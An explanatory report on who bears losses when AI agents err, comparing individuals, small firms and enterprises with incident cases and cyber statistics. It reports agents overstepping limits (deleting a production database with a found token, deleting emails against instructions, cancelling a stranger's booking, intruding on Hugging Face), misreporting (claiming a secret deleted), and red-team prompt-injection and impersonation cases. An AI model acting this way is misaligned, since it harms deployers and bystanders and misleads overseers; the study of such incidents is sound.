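# Who should bear the risk of deploying AI agents: individuals, small firms or enterprises

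## Agents, the people who deploy them, and what bearing risk means

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as editing files, sending messages or making payments, with little step-by-step direction from a person. People use agents to answer customers, write software, book travel and keep accounts. If an agent pays the wrong bill, someone may lose money. Who bears that loss depends on contracts, insurance, liability law and payment rules, which can work quite differently for individuals, small firms and large enterprises.

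### From chatbot to agent

Suppose the bakery receives an emailed invoice for £1,840 of flour. With a chatbot, the owner pastes in the invoice and asks whether the total looks right. The chatbot only produces text, so a wrong answer has no effect until the owner believes it, opens the banking app and types in the amount.

With an agent, the owner connects the software to the bakery's inbox, accounting program and bank account, and writes an instruction such as "pay supplier invoices when they fall due". The agent then works in a loop. A language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) processes the email and generates a request in a fixed format, such as one to look up the supplier in the accounts, rather than a reply for a person to read. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. The model then generates further requests, one after another, to compare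 the invoice with the order, check the bank details against the ones on file, send £1,840, mark the invoice as paid and email the supplier a confirmation. The loop stops when the model's output marks the job as finished or when a rule in the software ends it.

Unlike a chatbot's mistake, an agent's can take effect before anybody has looked at it. If the model drops the decimal point from £1,840.00, a chatbot only displays £184,000, but an agent sends it, provided the account holds that much and no limit blocks the payment. Mistakes also carry forward. If an agent picks the wrong supplier at the start, every later step builds on that error. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 and prepared with the help of more than 100 experts, listed recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the things that leading AI systems still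 did badly. Agents have become much more capable since then, but people also give more capable agents longer jobs and watch them less, so it isn't obvious that total losses will fall.

The line between chatbots and agents is blurry. Many chatbots can now search the web or run code, and an owner can set an agent to ask before every payment, so that the owner checks the amount first, as they would with a chatbot's answer. When working out losses, what the system can do without anyone's approval matters more than whether it is called a chatbot or an agent.

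### The parties

The bakery's agent probably came with its accounting software, and the accounting company probably didn't train the underlying language model. More likely it rents access to a model from an AI laboratory and has written the rest itself: the connection to the bank, the model's instructions, and the screen where the owner approves things. In this report, *developer* means either company, and *application seller* means the one that sells the agent product, here the accounting company. The distinction often matters because the laboratory may have no contract with the bakery and may not know which bank account the model is working on, while the application seller decides whether the agent needs the owner's approval before it pays.

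The *deployer* is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work and gives it access, which here is the bakery. Some laws define the word more narrowly, which matters when a court has to decide who is liable. The user, who gives the agent its instructions, may be someone else. In a large company, the IT department connects the agent, lawyers negotiate the contract, and a clerk in accounts tells the agent what to do. The clerk is the user, but the company is the deployer. In the bakery, the owner does all of this. Someone who connects an agent to a personal current account to handle household bills is also both user and deployer, and has no employer to bear any of the risk.

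Companies do not always know that they are deployers. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study of security incidents by the American telecoms company, found that 67% of people who used AI services on their work devices did so through non-corporate accounts. It also found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on those devices, up from 15% a year earlier. These figures cover AI services in general, not agents specifically, but employees could use agents in the same way. If a clerk connects a personal agent account to the company inbox, the clerk has deployed the agent, on whatever terms the clerk clicked through, but the company's data and money are at stake.

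A *third party* is anyone else affected by the agent's actions, such as the flour supplier or a customer who ordered a wedding cake. Security writers often use the phrase for an outside provider of services or software that an organisation relied on, as Verizon does when it reports that 48% of breaches had third-party involvement. In discussions of liability, the third party is usually the victim of the trouble, while a provider of this kind may well be its cause.

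### Small by whose measure

This report compares individuals, small firms and enterprises (large organisations) as deployers of AI agents. No common definition separates small firms from enterprises, and official definitions differ widely.

Under the European Commission's *SME definition*, a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Among SMEs, a small firm has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million, and a micro firm has fewer than 10 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million. A firm that belongs to a larger group may have to add in the group's figures, so a carmaker's eight-person subsidiary may not count as micro. SMEs make up 99% of all businesses. The Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of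 small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) defines a category just above them, the small mid-cap, for firms that exceed the SME limits but have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

In the United States, the Small Business Administration (SBA) sets the size limits for small businesses industry by industry. The SBA's *Table of size standards* explains that a limit is usually a number of employees or average annual receipts, and that it includes a firm's subsidiaries and affiliates. A plumbing contractor counts as small with up to $19 million in receipts, a soybean farm with up to $2.25 million, and a retail bakery with up to 500 employees. The SBA's *Small Business Size Standards* (2026) lists these limits in an August 2026 proposal to replace nearly all the current ones. The proposal would change the limits to 550 employees for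 the plumbing contractor, 2,700 for the soybean farm and 1,000 for the bakery.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) currently caps its size standards at $47 million in receipts and 1,500 employees, but its proposed system has no maximum, according to Coleman's *SBA Proposes a Much Bigger Definition of "Small"* (2026). The law firm Wiley Rein warned in *SBA Proposes to Fundamentally Redefine "Small Business"* (2026) that some multibillion-dollar public companies could qualify as small. The SBA later extended the comment period to 20 November 2026, according to SmallGovCon's *Comment Period on Proposed Size Standards and Methodology Extended* (2026). The current limits apply until a final rule takes effect.

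Statistics on cyber incidents define firm size in still other ways. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), based on interviews with 2,112 businesses, classifies them by headcount alone as micro (1–9 employees), small (10–49), medium (50–249) or large (250 or more). Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), an analysis of about 70,000 American cyber-insurance claims, uses revenue alone. It groups small and medium-sized businesses together below $25 million and defines large enterprises as those above $250 million.

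| Source | Measure | Small end | Middle | Large end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Staff, plus turnover or balance sheet | Micro: under 10 staff, up to €2 million. Small: under 50 staff, up to €10 million | Medium: under 250 staff, up to €50 million turnover or €43 million balance sheet | Everything above, including small mid-caps |
| SBA (current limits) | Staff or receipts, by industry | Small: up to the industry's limit, at most 1,500 staff or $47 million | No such category | Everything above the limit |
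| DSIT | Staff | Micro: 1–9. Small: 10–49 | Medium: 50–249 | 250 or more |
| Verizon | Revenue | Small and medium: under $25 million | Mid-market: $25–250 million | Over $250 million |

A chain of retail bakeries with 400 staff and $40 million in revenue would be a small business to the SBA, mid-market by Verizon's revenue line, and large by DSIT's headcount bands. A wholesaler with 12 staff and $30 million in revenue would be small by DSIT's bands but mid-market by Verizon's line. So a claim such as "small businesses lose more" means little without the cut-off, and two studies that seem to contradict each other may have counted different firms. Some publications don't give a cut-off, including the executive summary of Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which devotes a page to small and medium-sized businesses.

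The European definition determines who gets access to support programmes and lighter paperwork. The American one is meant to reflect the legal idea that a small business is "not dominant in its field of operations", which concerns competition rather than cash reserves. Neither was designed to measure how well a firm survives a loss. Headcount is, however, a rough guide to whether anyone on the staff knows how to configure an agent safely. DSIT observes that organisations with fewer than 50 employees typically don't employ a cyber-security or IT professional. That seems a better reason to care about the 50-employee line than anything in the official definitions.

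Most firms fall below that line. Excluding people who work alone, 81% of UK businesses are micro and another 16% are small. An overall percentage for "UK businesses", weighted to match the population, therefore mostly reflects firms with fewer than ten people.

People who work alone are harder to classify. The EU's legal annex, *SME Definition*, counts a self-employed person as an enterprise, while DSIT's survey leaves out sole traders. A freelance illustrator whose agent empties the business account is therefore a micro-enterprise under the EU definition but missing from the British figures, and may well pay rent from the same account. The Crime Survey for England and Wales covers private individuals, but DSIT cautions that its own results and that survey's are not directly comparable. Ranking individuals, small firms and enterprises on a single scale thus requires combining sources that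 don't quite match.

### Whose loss, and what it means to bear it

Some of the damage an agent does falls on its deployer. If the bakery's agent pays the flour invoice twice or deletes a year of accounts, the bakery suffers an *own loss* (insurers say first-party loss). Damage to someone who is neither the deployer nor a developer is *third-party harm*, as when the agent emails the supplier's bank details to everyone in the address book or cancels a customer's wedding cake. A single mistake can cause both. After the bank details are emailed, the supplier may lose money, and the bakery may spend a week apologizing and lose a customer or two.

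The deployer bears an own loss unless they can get someone else to cover it. With third-party harm, the victim has to seek compensation, and the deployer is an obvious source. The victim also had no say in whether an agent was used. The bride and groom only ordered a cake, while the bakery chose to use an agent and presumably benefits from it.

"Bearing the risk" also has at least three meanings, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the agent pays £1,840 from the bakery's account to a fraudster who sent a convincing fake invoice. The bakery bears the risk in the sense that it *suffers the loss first*. The owner may then try to recover the money from the bank, an insurer or the application seller. Whoever is out of pocket once those claims are settled bears the risk in the sense of *being made to pay for the loss afterwards*. Somebody may also have borne the risk in the sense of having *the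 duty to prevent the loss*, for instance by checking new bank details by telephone or by building a product that refuses to pay an unfamiliar account until a person has confirmed it.

The initial loss, the final loss and the duty to prevent the loss can fall on three different parties. The bakery loses the money, the bank refunds it, and the application seller, which was in the best position to stop the payment, pays nothing. A refund that arrives after three months repays the bakery but doesn't help with this Friday's wages, so a firm can be fully protected from the final loss and still fail because of the initial one. When somebody complains that small firms bear too much of the risk of AI agents, the remedy depends on which burden they mean. Faster refunds would deal with the initial loss, a change in liability law or contract terms might deal with the final loss, and a better product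 may deal with the duty to prevent it.

Two questions remain. One is who should pay when an agent causes a loss, and whether the answer should depend on the deployer's size. The other is who should get which protective settings. A product can ship with a *safety default*, a protective setting that applies unless the deployer changes it, such as a daily spending limit or a rule that a person must approve each new payee. An enterprise with its own security staff may find such a setting a nuisance and replace it with its own controls. The bakery's owner may never open the settings page, which would leave the bakery with whatever the seller chose.

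One could consistently think that the bakery should pay for its agent's mistakes and that the seller should ship the agent with the strictest settings available. But who pays affects how careful each side is. A seller that never has to cover a wrong payment has less reason to keep approval screens that customers complain about, and a deployer has less reason to read those screens if it always gets its money back.

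## How an agent's mistake becomes a loss for a person, a small firm or an enterprise

An agent's mistake becomes a loss in stages. The deployer first gives the agent access to accounts, files or systems, which sets its *reach*, meaning everything it could damage with those permissions. The agent then makes an error, or follows an instruction that an outsider has planted in something it reads, and acts on it. Eventually somebody notices the damage, and somebody tries to undo it. A good control at any of these stages can prevent the loss or reduce it. But controls require money, or staff who know how to set them up, and a small firm such as a bakery has less of both than a bank.

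### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car-rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The next day, the founder, Jer Crane, described how it happened in a long post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

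The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then the flagship model of the AI laboratory Anthropic. It was doing a routine job in a staging environment (a separate copy of the system for trying out changes) when it hit a login credential that didn't match. Without asking, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a block of storage) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It needed an API token, a long password that lets one program send commands to another, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it also allowed live data to be deleted. The agent sent one request, which Railway's system didn't require it to confirm. Nine seconds later the database was gone, along with the backups stored in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

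Crane had done much of what suppliers recommend. PocketOS had a staging environment, its project settings contained written safety rules, and it was paying for the most expensive model available. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, which is the "confession" of the title. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked for an explanation will generate a plausible one whether or not it matches what led to the deletion. The list does suggest that the rules were in the text the model was working from and didn't stop it.

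On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest customers no longer had an account in the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them. Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

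PocketOS got its data back on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib's (2026) report for ABC News, says that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper stepped in. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway keeps "disaster backups" of customers' data at another site, in addition to the backups customers schedule themselves. He says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on screen and that PocketOS recovered everything.

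Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. He also acknowledged that Railway handled deletions inconsistently. A person who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API, which software uses, took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API too. So even by Railway's account, PocketOS was exposed to a hazard that Railway could remove within days.

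None of these accounts mentions compensation. Crane had contacted lawyers before the recovery, but Leib's report doesn't mention a claim. As far as the public record shows, each firm bore its own losses. PocketOS lost a weekend and was left with whatever billing clean-up remained, and Railway spent some staff time. The rental firms lost a Saturday to emergency paperwork, although they had not chosen to use the agent.

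PocketOS was also lucky, because Railway doesn't promise this kind of rescue to everyone. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's help forum, a children's science-education business in Atlantic Canada that had wiped its own database asked for the same help PocketOS had received. One reply was that these were "very different scenarios", since the PocketOS agent had deleted the storage itself, while this customer had emptied a database inside its storage. In *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, another customer asked about a project deleted some months earlier, and Railway replied automatically that it doesn't restore data after "user-initiated actions like this". Railway may have sound technical reasons for treating these customers differently. But Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and most small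 firms can't count on that much publicity when they need a chief executive's attention.

### Access

The PocketOS agent could do so much damage because the credential it found allowed it. How much a deployer can limit an agent's access depends partly on how many people the deployer employs.

Some individuals run an agent on a home computer. Many do this with OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that connects a language model to a person's files, messages and online accounts. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenClaw on a personal machine has access by default to all the files, credentials and services on it. For many people, that includes family photographs, tax records and a browser already logged in to their bank.

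*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a report from the data-security company Cyera, advises that an agent should never have more permissions than the employee it works for. This rule gives a large company a lot of protection because the company can divide permissions among its employees. If the clerk in accounts can't delete the customer database, neither can the clerk's agent. The rule gives the bakery almost no protection, because the owner can do everything and so the owner's agent can too.

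Some of Railway's controls have the same limitation. Abdelwahab explains that administrators can hide a live system's settings from other team members or block certain actions for non-administrators. In a one-person firm, the only member is an administrator, so these controls don't restrict an agent that uses the owner's account. The owner could create a second, restricted account for the agent. This costs little, but the owner has to know it's worth doing, and small firms typically have no IT specialist to tell them.

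Enterprises have more systems, more old credentials in forgotten files, and employees who connect agents without telling anyone. They are better able to limit an agent's access than individuals or small firms are, but they also have more to limit, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

### Errors and planted instructions

An agent that has been given access to someone's accounts may not follow its instructions. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs research at Meta on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), connected the AI agent OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her main inbox the agent deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, she wrote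 in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete emails, but it includes Yue's explanation of the cause. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a conversation grows long, the software condenses the older parts, a process called context compaction. According to Yue, compaction dropped the instruction to wait for approval.

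Yue knows far more about AI than almost any bakery owner, and she had tested the agent first. But she tested it on a small inbox, which couldn't reveal a fault that appeared only with a large one. Her safeguard was also only a written instruction. Crane concluded from PocketOS that the written rules agents receive are "advisory, not enforcing". If an email account doesn't let the agent delete anything, that limit holds whatever happens to the conversation. Written instructions are free and take no skill, which is presumably why individuals and small firms rely on them.

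Outsiders can also cause an agent's mistake. In *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Suppose the bakery receives an invoice with a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the flour supplier's bank details with new ones. The owner sees an ordinary invoice, but the model receives the owner's standing instructions and the invoice's full text as one sequence of tokens (short chunks of text). The application can label the two parts, and training can make a model more likely to respect the labels, but the labels are also just tokens in that sequence. Shapira and colleagues conclude that prompt injection is a structural feature of such systems rather than a fixable bug.

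An agent is especially exposed when it has access to private data, can communicate externally and reads content from strangers. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) quotes a description of this combination as the "lethal trifecta". The bakery's agent has all three, as would practically any agent that handles a business's email. Yue Xiao, a computer scientist at the College of William & Mary, told the same reporters that stealing personal data from OpenClaw users by prompt injection was relatively easy. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that the program was "simply not done yet".

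Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents on isolated machines and gave each agent an email account, access to a group chat, file storage and the ability to run commands. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases. Agents carried out requests from people who weren't their owners, and one gave a list of 124 emails to a stranger who claimed to be in a hurry. Another refused to reveal a fictional owner's Social Security number, then forwarded the complete email that contained it. An outsider persuaded one agent to store a link to a rulebook that the outsider could edit later, and that agent passed the link to a second agent.

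The agents also resisted many attacks. They refused to follow instructions hidden in encoded text, in an image and behind fake administrator tags, and they refused to forge the sender of an email. But attackers can keep trying. Several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before somebody found a way that worked. The study was a search for weaknesses and didn't try to estimate how often agents fail. Its agents also ran with almost no restrictions, and newer models have come out since. A hobbyist might well deploy agents like that, though an enterprise hopefully would not.

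If a bakery and a bank rent the same model, it is equally easy to trick in both places. An enterprise is a richer target, which should attract more skilled attackers. But obscurity doesn't protect a small firm much, because a criminal can send the same invoice containing malicious instructions to 50,000 small firms for almost nothing. A firm's size probably matters more after the agent has followed the instructions.

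### Noticing the damage

People usually notice a missing database within minutes, but other damage can go unnoticed for months if nobody is looking for it. An enterprise can pay people to watch logs and spending around the clock. In a small firm, a problem that starts on Friday evening may run until Monday. Halamish and Tokarev list one agent that got stuck in a loop and made 2.3 million paid requests in one weekend, which cost $47,000, and another that spent $4,200 in three hours.

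An agent's report of what it did is a poor substitute for a person checking. In one of the *Agents of Chaos* cases, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the online mailbox, where the agent's owner later saw it. The owner had lost a working email connection, and anyone who relied on the report would have wrongly believed that the secret had been deleted.

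Late detection can also make a backup useless. Railway's *Backups*, a page of customer instructions, describes daily copies that are kept for six days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89. If the bakery's agent starts recording invoices under the wrong supplier and nobody notices for four months, every surviving copy contains the error. The owner would then have to correct the accounts by hand. A firm whose outside accountant checks the books each month has a decent chance of catching this in time, and a better one than an individual with no accountant.

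### Recovery in a large company

An agent can make the initial mistake at a large company too. Halamish and Tokarev summarise a press report about at least two outages at Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), involving the company's own AI coding tools. In one, an agent called Kiro was troubleshooting a problem when it chose to "delete and recreate" part of a live system. The outage lasted about 13 hours and affected the systems for analysing cloud costs. Their summary doesn't include Amazon's side, so it isn't enough to determine how much of the blame belongs to the agent and how much to the people who gave it access.

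As at PocketOS, the agent met an obstacle and deleted something live to get past it. Amazon's engineers could start repairs without asking anyone, because Amazon had built and deployed the agent and owned the machines it ran on. Crane had to wait for a supplier to tell him whether recovery was possible. The cost-analysis tool was also just one of a great many AWS services, while the lost database was what PocketOS sold.

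An individual has the fewest options. A law professor asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. If an individual has no recent copy, probably nobody else does. The lost work may have little monetary value but still take months to redo. Such a loss would never appear in insurance claims or business surveys.

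### Losses that land on strangers

Most of the damage so far has fallen on deployers or their customers. An agent can also harm people who have no connection with the deployer, even if the deployer is small.

An Australian man, whom Information Age calls Andrew, asked OpenClaw to book his morning gym classes. *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agent found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months beyond the normal limit. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The system let customers cancel each other's reservations, so the agent removed a stranger from the list. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security agency, said in a notice of 11 August 2026 that the agent couldn't reverse the removal (ASD, 2026).

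Losing a place in a gym class is a tiny harm. But Andrew's agent had only the access any customer gets, and it could do more than anyone intended because the gym's software was weak. A small business can therefore be harmed by agents without deploying one. If the bakery's online order form has a similar hole, a customer's agent may find it while looking for an earlier delivery slot. In its notice, ASD warned organisations that run online services that agents might find and exploit such weaknesses at speed and scale, and it asked software makers to take precautions appropriate to their size. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review what they do, which is reasonable, although Andrew probably thought booking a gym class was a low-risk task.

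At the other extreme, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share machine-learning tools. SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* reports that Hugging Face spotted the intrusion itself. OpenAI had both developed and deployed the agents, and it had more expertise in containing agents than nearly any other company, but it still harmed a third party. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, complained to SBS News that the public is relying on OpenAI's goodwill to find out what is happening. A victim without Hugging Face's technical staff might not have noticed the break-in, or might not have known whom to hold responsible.

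The two cases differ in what the victim can do next. OpenAI is easy to find and can afford to pay. The person who lost a place in the gym queue would first have to learn that an agent was involved, then identify Andrew, and would probably decide not to bother.

### How often this happens, and to whom

Individual cases can show how losses arise but not who suffers them most often. Crane's story became famous partly because Crane could tell it well. Enterprises have reasons to keep quiet about their losses, and people who lose their own files mostly start again without publicizing it.

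Halamish and Tokarev attempted the largest count among the sources here. They gathered 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with a language model and reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases that they considered relevant to enterprises, including 188 in which an AI system did direct harm with no outside attacker. Only 27 cases date from January to November 2025, and the numbers rise steeply from December. They link this rise to the spread of coding agents, which seems likely, but wider use, greater press interest and riskier agents would each raise the count too.

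The catalogue comes from a company that sells protection against such incidents. Its three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218, matching neither 188 nor 344. Three incidents listed as separate each involved a bill of $47,000, so one story may have been counted more than once. According to the entry on PocketOS, some recent data was permanently lost, but Railway says it recovered everything. The catalogue is still of some use. Of the 137 cases classed as real-world damage, 65 were deletions of data or code, 30 were disruptions of services, 23 were silent corruption of information and 19 were financial harm, an order that fits the cases above fairly well.

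The published catalogue doesn't break down its entries by the size of the victim. The word "enterprise" in its description isn't a reliable guide to size, because the examples include a user who lost much of a Windows hard drive, a cryptocurrency trader whose agent moved about 1,446 digital dollars between accounts without permission, and PocketOS.

Surveys give much higher numbers. Claw Times reports on a study by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Token Security, in which 65% of organisations said that AI agents had caused them at least one cyber-security incident in the past twelve months. Data exposure was the most common consequence, at 61%, while financial loss stood at 35%. If those percentages apply to the organisations that had an incident, about 23% of all respondents lost money (0.65 × 0.35). The survey can't be measuring the same thing as the worldwide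 catalogue of 188 cases, because respondents can count minor leaks that were never made public and so wouldn't appear in the catalogue. The study's title refers to enterprises, and the reported figures aren't split by size, so we can infer little from them about the bakery.

No dataset yet gives the rate of agent incidents by size of deployer. To calculate it, a researcher would need to count incidents among individuals, small firms and enterprises using the same definition, and know how many of each run agents and with what access. General figures on AI adoption can't provide that second part on their own, because they may count a firm whose owner drafts emails with a chatbot the same way as a firm whose agent pays invoices. For now, the nearest substitute is statistics on ordinary cyber incidents, which go back further and include figures by firm size.

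## Whether small businesses suffer the most cyber incidents

Small firms make up nearly all the victims of cyber incidents, but a given small firm is less likely than a given large one to have an incident in any year. The common description of small businesses as the most exposed is therefore true of the number of victims but not of each firm's risk. If small firms were more likely to have incidents, and if agent incidents followed the same pattern, that alone would be a case for protecting small deployers.

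### Counting victims

The most striking figure in favour of the claim comes from Verizon's full 2026 breach report and concerns ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. Where Verizon knew the victim's size, about 96% of ransomware victims were small or medium-sized businesses. Verizon's cut-off is 1,000 employees, four times the British survey's threshold for a large business, so a company with 900 staff and its own security department is in the same group as a bakery.

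The 96% is less alarming than it sounds, because nearly all firms are small. Of every 1,000 UK businesses with employees, about 810 are micro, 160 are small and 30 are medium or large. In DSIT's UK survey, 42% of micro businesses, 46% of small ones, 65% of medium ones and 69% of large ones reported a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. At those rates, about 340 micro, 74 small and 20 larger businesses would be victims. About 95% of the victims would therefore have fewer than 50 employees, even though the larger firms were roughly one and a half times as likely to be victims.

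Ransomware hits small firms disproportionately only if their share of victims exceeds their share of all firms. Small firms make up 96% of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data, but the SBA estimates that 99.9% of American businesses are small. If the same were true of the firms that Verizon's data represent, the other 0.1% would account for 4% of victims, or 40 times their share. That multiple is very rough, because the SBA defines small firms differently and Verizon's cases come from 145 countries. But it suggests that ransomware hits large firms disproportionately, whereas Verizon's executive summary calls small organisations "disproportionally impacted by Ransomware". The summary could still be right in another sense, if ransomware makes up a larger share of small firms' breaches than of large firms' breaches. That would help a small firm decide what kind of breach to prepare for,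 but not estimate how likely a breach is.

Verizon also doesn't know the size of most victims. Of the 22,625 breaches in its data, 7,153 were at small organisations, 466 at large ones, and 15,006 at organisations of unknown size. Small organisations' share of all breaches could be anywhere from 32% to 98%, depending on how many of those 15,006 were at small organisations.

The cases where the victim's size is known also look unusual. Outsiders caused practically 100% of the breaches at small firms, and nearly every recorded incident at a small firm was a confirmed breach, compared with 71% of incidents in the whole dataset. Small firms surely have some breaches caused by employees' mistakes, such as emailing a file to the wrong customer, so Verizon's contributors probably record the victim's size more often for certain kinds of case, including ransomware. Verizon warns that very common types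 of breach, such as ransomware, may be overrepresented because so many samples are available.

In an appendix to the same report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue cautions readers against treating its percentages as probabilities. Ransomware was present in 48% of the breaches, but that doesn't mean a firm has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack, because the data cover only organisations whose breaches were detected and reported. The 96% has the same limitation. The bakery's owner would want to know how many similar bakeries had no breach, but Verizon's data don't include those bakeries.

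### The chance that a given firm has an incident

The UK survey includes firms that had no incident, so its percentages are incident rates. They rise with each step in firm size, from 42% for the smallest to 69% for the largest. They also include many trivial events. Phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick recipients into clicking a link or giving away information, affected 38% of all businesses. Among businesses that had any breach or attack, 51% had only phishing, and just 19% reported any negative outcome.

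DSIT also gives rates for cyber crimes, a narrower category defined by British law and official counting rules. These affected 17% of micro businesses, 24% of small ones, 41% of medium ones and 48% of large ones. A large business was 2.8 times as likely as a micro business to have experienced a cyber crime, but only 1.6 times as likely to have reported any breach or attack. Even this narrower category is mostly phishing. 3% of businesses experienced a cyber crime other than phishing, and only 1% had a ransomware attack.

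The gap is larger in insurance claims. Coalition (2026), a cyber insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries, reported that businesses with over $100 million in revenue claimed five times as often as smaller ones. Claims are much rarer than incidents in the UK survey because businesses don't claim for minor incidents, such as a phishing email that a clerk deleted. Coalition's overall claims rate was 1.54% in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026).

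The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) reports the most extreme ratio. Cyentia, a research firm, analysed a commercial database of more than 150,000 incidents, compiled from public sources such as company filings, lawsuits and breach notices. It compared the number of incidents in each revenue band with the data company Dun & Bradstreet's count of firms in that band. The ratio was 0.53 for firms with less than $10 million in revenue and 620 for firms with more than $100 billion.

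The study's multiples, such as 620 for the largest corporations, make sense if 1 stands for the average firm. A firm in the top band then has 620 times as many recorded incidents as the average firm, and about 1,170 times as many as a firm in the bottom band (620 ÷ 0.53). One passage in the study instead says that the largest corporations had 620 times more incidents than there are such corporations. That can't be literally true of a year's incidents, because the study reports about 3,000 incidents a quarter, and twenty companies with 620 incidents each would account for the whole year's total.

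### Why the same database gives a ratio of 1,170 and a ratio of 6

The gap is much smaller in an appendix to the study, where the Cyentia Institute models the probability that a firm has at least one incident in a year. That probability is 0.60 times the overall median for firms with revenue below $10 million and 3.46 times the median for those above $100 billion, so the largest firms are just under six times as likely as the smallest to have an incident.

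Most of the difference probably arises because Cyentia calculates the two figures over different sets of firms. The ratio of 1,170 uses an estimate of all firms, while the modelled probability uses only firms already in the incident database. A bakery with no publicly recorded incident counts only in the first calculation.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a country has a million small firms, of which 10,000 have ever appeared in the database and 500 have an incident this year. It also has 100 giant firms, of which 95 have appeared in the database and 30 have an incident this year.

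| Denominator | Small firms | Giant firms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 500 of 1,000,000 = 0.05% | 30 of 100 = 30% | 600 |
| Firms already in the database | 500 of 10,000 = 5% | 30 of 95 = 31.6% | 6.3 |

The incidents are the same in both rows. Dividing by only the firms that have ever been in the database hardly changes the rate for giant firms, since almost all of them have been in it, but it multiplies the small firms' rate by 100.

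The two calculations also treat repeated incidents differently. A corporation with twenty incidents in a year adds twenty to the total number of incidents, but it counts only once toward the probability of having at least one.

Cyentia chose the narrower denominator because it doesn't know how many organisations exist worldwide. It also argues that firms prone to future incidents have probably had one before, so the higher estimate is safer for managing risk. That is reasonable for a company planning its defences, but the estimate will tend to overstate the chance of an incident for the bakery, which may never have had one. The ratio of 1,170 has a better denominator for comparing all firms, but it depends on small firms' incidents becoming public as reliably as large firms' do, which they almost certainly don't.

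The top band also includes only the few companies in the world with more than $100 billion in annual revenue, and most enterprises that deploy agents will be far smaller. If we compare firms under $10 million with firms between $100 million and $1 billion, the ratio falls to about 14 using all firms (7.2 ÷ 0.53) and about 1.3 using the modelled probabilities (0.80 ÷ 0.60).

| Source | What counts | Smaller firms | Larger firms | Ratio |
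|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | Any breach or attack the firm noticed | 42% (1–9 staff) | 69% (250 or more staff) | 1.6 |
| DSIT | Cyber crime | 17% (1–9 staff) | 48% (250 or more staff) | 2.8 |
| Coalition | Insurance claims | Up to $100 million revenue | Over $100 million revenue | 5 |
| Cyentia Institute | Modelled chance of a public incident, among firms already in the database | 0.60 times the median (under $10 million) | 3.46 times the median (over $100 billion) | 5.8 |
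| Cyentia Institute | Public incidents, relative to all firms | 0.53 times the average (under $10 million) | 620 times the average (over $100 billion) | About 1,170 |

The ratios aren't comparable with one another because the size bands and events differ, but the larger firms have the higher rate in every row.

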